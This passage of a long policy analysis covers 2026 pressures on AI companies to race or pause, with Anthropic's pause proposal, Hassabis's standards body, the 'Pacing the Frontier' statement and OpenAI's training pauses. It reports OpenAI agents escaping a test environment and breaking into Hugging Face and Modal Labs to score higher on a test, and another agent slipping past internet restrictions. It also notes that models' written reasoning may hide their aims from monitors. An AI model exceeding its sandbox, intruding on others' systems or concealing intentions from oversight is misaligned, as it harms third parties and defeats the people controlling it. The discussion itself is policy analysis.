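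New shareholders will have little power to force Amodei to race or to stop him from accepting lower profits for the sake of safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company controlled by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can't consider profit alone. Investors can still influence Anthropic through its share price, which affects how easily it can raise money and how much its employees' shares are worth. Meta's shareholders have similarly little power over Zuckerberg.

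Some outside pressure also discourages caution. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation and make customers delay purchases, whatever the courts decided. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in these filings, so a warning doesn't mean that executives expect it to come true. But Anthropic had already lost government business when it wrote this one.

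Competition for staff gives leaders reasons both to keep developing models and to avoid seeming reckless. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million, although Meta said he was exaggerating how common such offers were. Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models might leave a company that paused, and those who hold shares would lose money if its value fell. Other researchers join because they care about safety, and would leave a company that seemed reckless. These pressures help explain why Anthropic's leaders make safety promises but are reluctant to let them stop the work.

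### The argument about China

American AI companies also compete with Chinese developers, who would not be bound by any agreement among American companies. The argument is that advanced AI will bring military and economic power, that Chinese developers will continue whatever American ones do, and that an authoritarian government with the best AI would be worse than the risks of moving fast. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states. OpenAI cited competition with China in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from state laws.

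The argument about competition with China is strongest against a long halt that applies only in America. A delay shorter than America's lead would reduce the lead but not eliminate it. At Davos, Amodei presented a ban on chip sales to China as a way out of the race. On his view, then, the Chinese threat is a reason to restrict chips first and slow down afterwards, rather than race indefinitely.

A leader who fears China should also be especially keen to protect the company's models, because a spy who steals one gets the benefit of years of research. Yet the study of the 2023 White House commitments found that companies disclosed least about protecting model weights, and Anthropic has made security against state theft a recommendation for the industry. Fear of losing to China doesn't explain Anthropic's decision, though cost and technical difficulty may.

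The argument about competition with China also depends on whether Chinese leaders would refuse to slow down. Outsiders know little about how Chinese leaders make such decisions, and those leaders may be racing partly because American companies are. The argument is even weaker against requests that would slow nobody down, such as protecting whistleblowers.

### "Better us than them"

Many leaders also believe their own company is the safest one to lead the race. Altman and Musk started OpenAI partly to keep Google from developing advanced AI first. Amodei and his co-founders then left OpenAI to start a company more focused on safety, and Musk presented xAI as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. These companies were all meant to make the race safer, but they also added competitors to it.

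In the two-company example, if A thinks its own racing adds no danger, it expects 9 points from racing alone instead of 7. The 3-point fine that would have stopped it before is no longer enough, because A would still get 6 points from racing and only 5 from slowing down. A leader who believes in the company's mission can therefore be harder to influence than one who only wants profit.

At most one company's leaders can be right that their company should stay ahead. Outside comparisons give this belief limited support. Anthropic led the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index with only a C+. Its leaders also have a financial interest in the belief, so their confidence is poor evidence for it.

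### Do outsiders know too little?

Leaders sometimes object that their critics don't understand the technology, as Altman did in response to the 2023 pause letter. People inside a company can test unreleased models, see internal forecasts and know which safeguards would be hard to build. A badly informed request could waste effort or even make a system less safe.

But outsiders know less largely because companies keep the information from them. When METR gained access to Anthropic's evidence, it found faults in the company's reasoning. Even Anthropic's own experts often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed the company's fixed thresholds, which is partly why it abandoned them. Executives may know far more than their critics about how a model works but be little better at predicting whether it will cause a disaster. And how much risk the public should accept isn't a purely technical question.

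### What competition doesn't explain

Companies have often been slow to grant requests that would give rivals little or nothing, which suggests that competition isn't their main reason for refusing. Google delayed its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI kept its harsh exit agreements until a journalist exposed them. A model card takes staff time and may reveal something useful to competitors, but Google later published cards on the day of release. Convenience, fear of embarrassment and a lack of consequences explain these delays better than competition does.

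Companies have also accepted disadvantages without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while other suppliers accepted them, and OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards against biological weapons on its own, and later reported that the cost was reasonable. Some competitors then adopted similar filters. In practice, one company can show others that a safeguard is practical, whereas in the example A's choice has no effect on B's.

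Even delaying a model isn't necessarily fatal to a company. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it was afraid of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the race began anyway, which supports Kaplan's view that one company's restraint doesn't stop the others. But Anthropic still became one of OpenAI's main rivals. Its revenue also rose in the quarter after the Commerce Department made it withdraw its two best models. These cases suggest that leaders exaggerate if they treat every delay as fatal, though both interruptions were short, and stopping all training for six months or more could do much greater harm.

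A leader who is truly stuck in a prisoner's dilemma should want someone to change the rules, because a fine that applies to everyone would raise each company's result from 1 point to 5. Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for strong regulation. Anthropic wrote in its policy that the best solution was probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments were adequate. Eight months later, it was circulating a bill in Congress that fell well short of this.

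## Why did leaders start asking for a way to slow down in 2026?

Until 2026, AI leaders usually answered requests to slow down by pointing to their rivals. That summer, Anthropic, Hassabis and OpenAI each said publicly that the industry might need a way to slow down together, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its training.

### Anthropic's proposal in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, is mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in it that the company had not reached that point, but that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

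Their evidence came from inside the company. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark admitted that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Anthropic also asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

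Favaro and Clark wanted developers and governments to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. They thought a meaningful pause would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to check that the others had stopped. An agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. They expected checking to be very hard, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a company that cheated could take the lead.

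Anthropic also said it expected that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers did the same and there was a reliable way to verify it. It could pause alone immediately, but thought this "accomplishes much less" because another company would take the lead.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarised Anthropic's statement as a call for the major laboratories to decelerate or pause. Anthropic had asked only for the option to do so. Its statement still went further than Hassabis had at Davos in January, when he said he thought he would advocate a general pause. Anthropic said what it expected to do in such a pause, though it did not promise to do it, and listed what an agreement would need.

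### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American organisation to test the most capable models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

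Hassabis said that if the situation became serious enough, the organisation's work could include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". His reason was that competition was pushing the technology ahead of anyone's understanding of it. He was confident that people could solve the technical problems, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space". He didn't explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or whether a company could refuse.

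Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of rival companies. He wanted the watchdog to start work before the end of the year. Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Altman and Nadella among those who praised the idea. Altman also proposed an American-led forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Amodei preferred a government agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block unsafe models.

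### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, a week after Hassabis's essay, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nolan reported that Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

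Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society would have time to prepare for what the models could do.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the means to slow the whole industry.

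The GitHub user akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from that evening, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes estimates of the share of each company's staff who signed, based on slightly later signature counts and LinkedIn staff totals.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
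| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | No estimate |

The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was the one conspicuous absence. Amodei was the only one of the five men who run the leading American developers to appear among the prominent names.

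Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. The next day, Altman told reporters at the Capitol that OpenAI had helped with the statement's wording. He also said he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable".

The signatories had both a competitive and a legal reason to ask for the government's help. Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, because competition law can prohibit rivals from agreeing to produce less.

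### What OpenAI stopped

By then OpenAI had already halted some work, as it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two main reasons it gave were the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. A month later it halted work again. Several of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results.

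| Work that OpenAI stopped | How long | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Some resumed fairly quickly after the break-in; many involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August | Stronger barriers around each run and between research systems and the internet |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Simulated attacks on its own research systems, and wider monitoring |
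| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs first, to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards |
| Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until 1 October, after an incident on 20 September | Training without access to the live internet |

Under the August rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources into safety.

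The monitors rely partly on reading the models' written reasoning. Fortune (2026) noted research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this reasoning doesn't always reveal a model's real aims. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

The new barriers failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped the affected run, then decided to pause the others until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for more gaps.

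While the work was on hold, OpenAI published guidelines for future training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which propose that a developer should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, with internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Three weeks later, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the block would be permanent.

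On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's rules for the whole life of a model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training run stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

These pauses are on the top step of the scale of responses because OpenAI delayed models. It wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the delays were short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September, 24 days after the August announcement, and that demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power may also lose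 less than usual by halting training, since it can use some of the same chips to serve customers.

### Did any rival slow down?

No other frontier developer announced a comparable pause. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rivals, but no joint pause followed. Anthropic, which had also disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, did not announce a pause in its training.

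METR's investigators were inside Anthropic during OpenAI's September pause. They estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate covers too long a period to show what Anthropic did in any particular week, but it gives no sign of a slowdown.

Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The declaration did not oblige it to pause, and it has not announced a pause since.

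This didn't break the conditional pledge in *When AI builds itself* either. Anthropic had said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did, but OpenAI's pauses didn't meet that condition, because they were brief, were meant to repair OpenAI's own systems, and couldn't be checked by rivals. The pledge therefore allowed Anthropic to carry on even after it warned in June about AI that speeds up its own development and announced in November that this was happening.

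### OpenAI's proposals for shared limits

In November, OpenAI's leaders became more specific about what the industry might agree to. Pachocki proposed limits for every developer, with "perplexity" as a shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so better models score lower. A score of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

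A single score for how well a model predicts text would be much easier to compare than a list of dangerous abilities. But the score depends on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces, so companies would need a common method. Reinforcement learning can also give a model new skills, including hacking, without making it better at predicting text.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to prove its safeguards before passing each level. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence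 to Keep Humans in Control*), and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

Thirteen months earlier, Altman had not signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. He now accepted its argument that developers should have to show they can control such a system before they build it. He did not accept the demand for strong public support, and he proposed standards that the companies would agree on among themselves.

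### Did their own models change their minds?

Incidents involving its own AI agents best explain OpenAI's pauses. The company stopped some of its research immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and stopped again after another agent reached the internet. It gave these incidents as reasons, even though they were embarrassing.

Anthropic and Hassabis made their proposals mainly in response to what models could do. The break-in can't explain them, because both proposals appeared before OpenAI disclosed it. Anthropic cited its own figures on automated research. Hassabis told Axios that the current risks from AI hacking were "warning shots", and that models anyone could download might have the same abilities within 18 months. In April, Anthropic had revealed that Mythos could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.

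The 28 July statement came a week after the disclosure, but its organisers had probably begun work before then, since two companies and hundreds of employees had to accept the wording. The break-in may have brought in more signatures.

### Did outsiders finally persuade them?

The leaders had largely accepted the general argument about AI's dangers years before 2026. Altman wrote about the danger in 2015, Hassabis talked about a possible pause in 2022, and both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A new argument from outside is therefore unlikely to have changed their view of the risk.

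Outsiders may have had more influence on the remedy leaders proposed. Semafor pointed out that Hassabis's essay followed "Plan A", a proposal by Kokotajlo and other researchers for international cooperation and a coordinated delay. But Hassabis had been promoting his own plan in private for months, so "Plan A" may not have influenced it.

The September proposals are a better test because they closely followed a specific request. On 3 September, five state legislators asked all frontier developers to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and independent organisations could check (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Six days later Lehane wrote that OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support",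 and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Altman's remarks to staff about a joint pause became public on 11 September.

The order of events is consistent with the legislators having influenced OpenAI, and their ideas are similar. However, OpenAI did not credit the legislators, and Altman had been talking about pacing since July. The legislators had also cited the recent hacking incidents, so they and OpenAI were partly reacting to the same events.

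Earlier proposals from outsiders probably mattered more. OpenAI could describe Astra as possibly "critical" because the company had a safety framework with defined levels, an idea that companies took from ARC Evals. Nolan reported that OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. OpenAI was partly following a written rule when it slowed down in August. Without one, its managers would have had to invent a response during a crisis.

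### Did their staff press them?

In July, a request to the government drew more than 1,100 signatures in a day. Staff signed it alongside Amodei and other senior executives, and OpenAI helped write the text. The staff were therefore not confronting their leaders, unlike the Google employees who petitioned their own managers to give up military contracts.

Staff may have influenced Altman more in September. Siddiqui connects Altman's remarks about a joint pause with resignations from OpenAI and widely shared warnings by former researchers. Altman was speaking to employees he needed to keep, so he had good reason to show he took their fears seriously. That pressure could explain what he said at the meeting, but OpenAI had already paused training in August.

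### Did they want rules that suited them?

Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares on 1 June, three days before it published its proposal. Fudan University noted the timing and the company's reported value of nearly $1 trillion. A warning that Claude might soon build its own successor also promotes Claude's abilities. But telling investors that the company's main technology might escape human control risks deterring them, and Anthropic's founders had worried about this long before they planned a listing.

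Hassabis gave a more direct sign of self-interest. He told Axios that the Commerce Department's sudden action against Anthropic in June was "a bit of a wake-up call". Any large developer would prefer a known test with a 30-day limit to an overnight ban. Google has been publicly traded for more than twenty years, so an upcoming stock listing can't explain his essay.

OpenAI's proposals for shared limits appeared within two weeks of California's lawsuit of 16 November. A company accused of carelessness benefits if the public sees loss of control as an industry-wide problem. The suit can't have prompted the earlier pauses, or the call for "extreme caution" that Pachocki made before 9 September. But California had begun investigating OpenAI after the July break-in, so the company's lawyers probably expected trouble.

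Self-interest explains the form of the proposals better than their timing. Each would apply to rivals too, and none would make a company stop for long while the others continued. A leader who feared losing control of AI and one who wanted to protect market share could both have supported them.

### Too weak, unworkable or self-serving?

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He thought "Pacing the Frontier" was "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too mild. He objected to the vague word "pace" and to the suggestion that better security and oversight might be enough. He wanted the text to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording but thought "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. The organisers had accepted a weaker text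 to get more powerful people to sign it, as had happened with the extinction statement in 2023.

The programmer Jeremy Howard criticised Anthropic's conduct in the meantime. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he suggested that the developer with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research but let everyone else use it. He wrote that Anthropic was doing the opposite and widening its advantage. Howard opposes a slowdown and wants the technology to be more open, so his suggestion was a test of whether Anthropic meant what it said. His rule would not stop progress, because rivals could use the best model to overtake its developer, but it would require the leader to give something up immediately, which Anthropic's proposal did not.

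The Internet Governance Project, a research group, considers any pause unworkable. It argues that every important government and company would have to take part, and that countries such as America, China, Russia and India would not trust one another enough to open their computing systems to inspection. Even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, nobody could force it to stop. An effective pause would also require intrusive surveillance of computing worldwide. The group had tried to help create a neutral international organisation to identify the sources of cyberattacks, and found it easier to design one than to get rival states to join.

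This is a serious objection to Anthropic's plan to research ways of checking compliance, since better methods won't give governments a reason to use them. It is weaker against a smaller agreement. Mowshowitz's article includes the reply that America and China could begin alone, because few other countries could build such systems and many would follow the two countries' lead. A limited agreement would leave gaps, but it might still provide the time the signatories wanted.

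Other critics worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups do not. In June, AI executives offered the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, a plan to set standards together. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to agree only if the standards were binding and governments and civil society also had a say in them.

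Huang and Zuckerberg both published essays in late July that presented widely available AI as a protection against control by a few companies, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Each also had a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who builds models and Meta wants people to use Meta's models.

Hassabis tried to answer the concern by exempting models below the frontier and reserving seats on the board for independent experts and supporters of open models. The effect of a slowdown would depend on how the companies designed it. A ceiling on the most capable models would let smaller developers catch up, but a freeze on everyone's training would preserve the current ranking, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the top.

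### The government's answer

The Trump administration has responded much more to the demand for testing than to the one for a way to slow down. Its June executive order, issued two days before Anthropic's proposal, created voluntary reviews before release. In July Hassabis said the "noises" he was hearing from officials were "very positive". Axios reported that Altman had discussed with the White House how to build tools for pacing AI, which he thought the government should control.

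Neither the accord that six companies signed with Trump in September nor the deadlines agreed on 3 December give anyone the power to coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis's standards body therefore looks unlikely to open before the end of the year. Four months after "Pacing the Frontier" called for an international effort, the administration had not publicly committed to it.

The administration has strong reasons to hesitate. Axios estimated that about 40 per cent of the American stock market's value depends on expectations about AI, and officials fear that slowing down would help China. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance, and anyone could download it. An American pause would not stop people from using or improving it.

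The companies could do some of the work without the US government. They could agree on how to measure a model's capabilities, invite the same inspectors and publish the conditions under which each would stop, and leave any joint limit on development until governments had settled the antitrust question. By early December, no two frontier developers had announced such an agreement.
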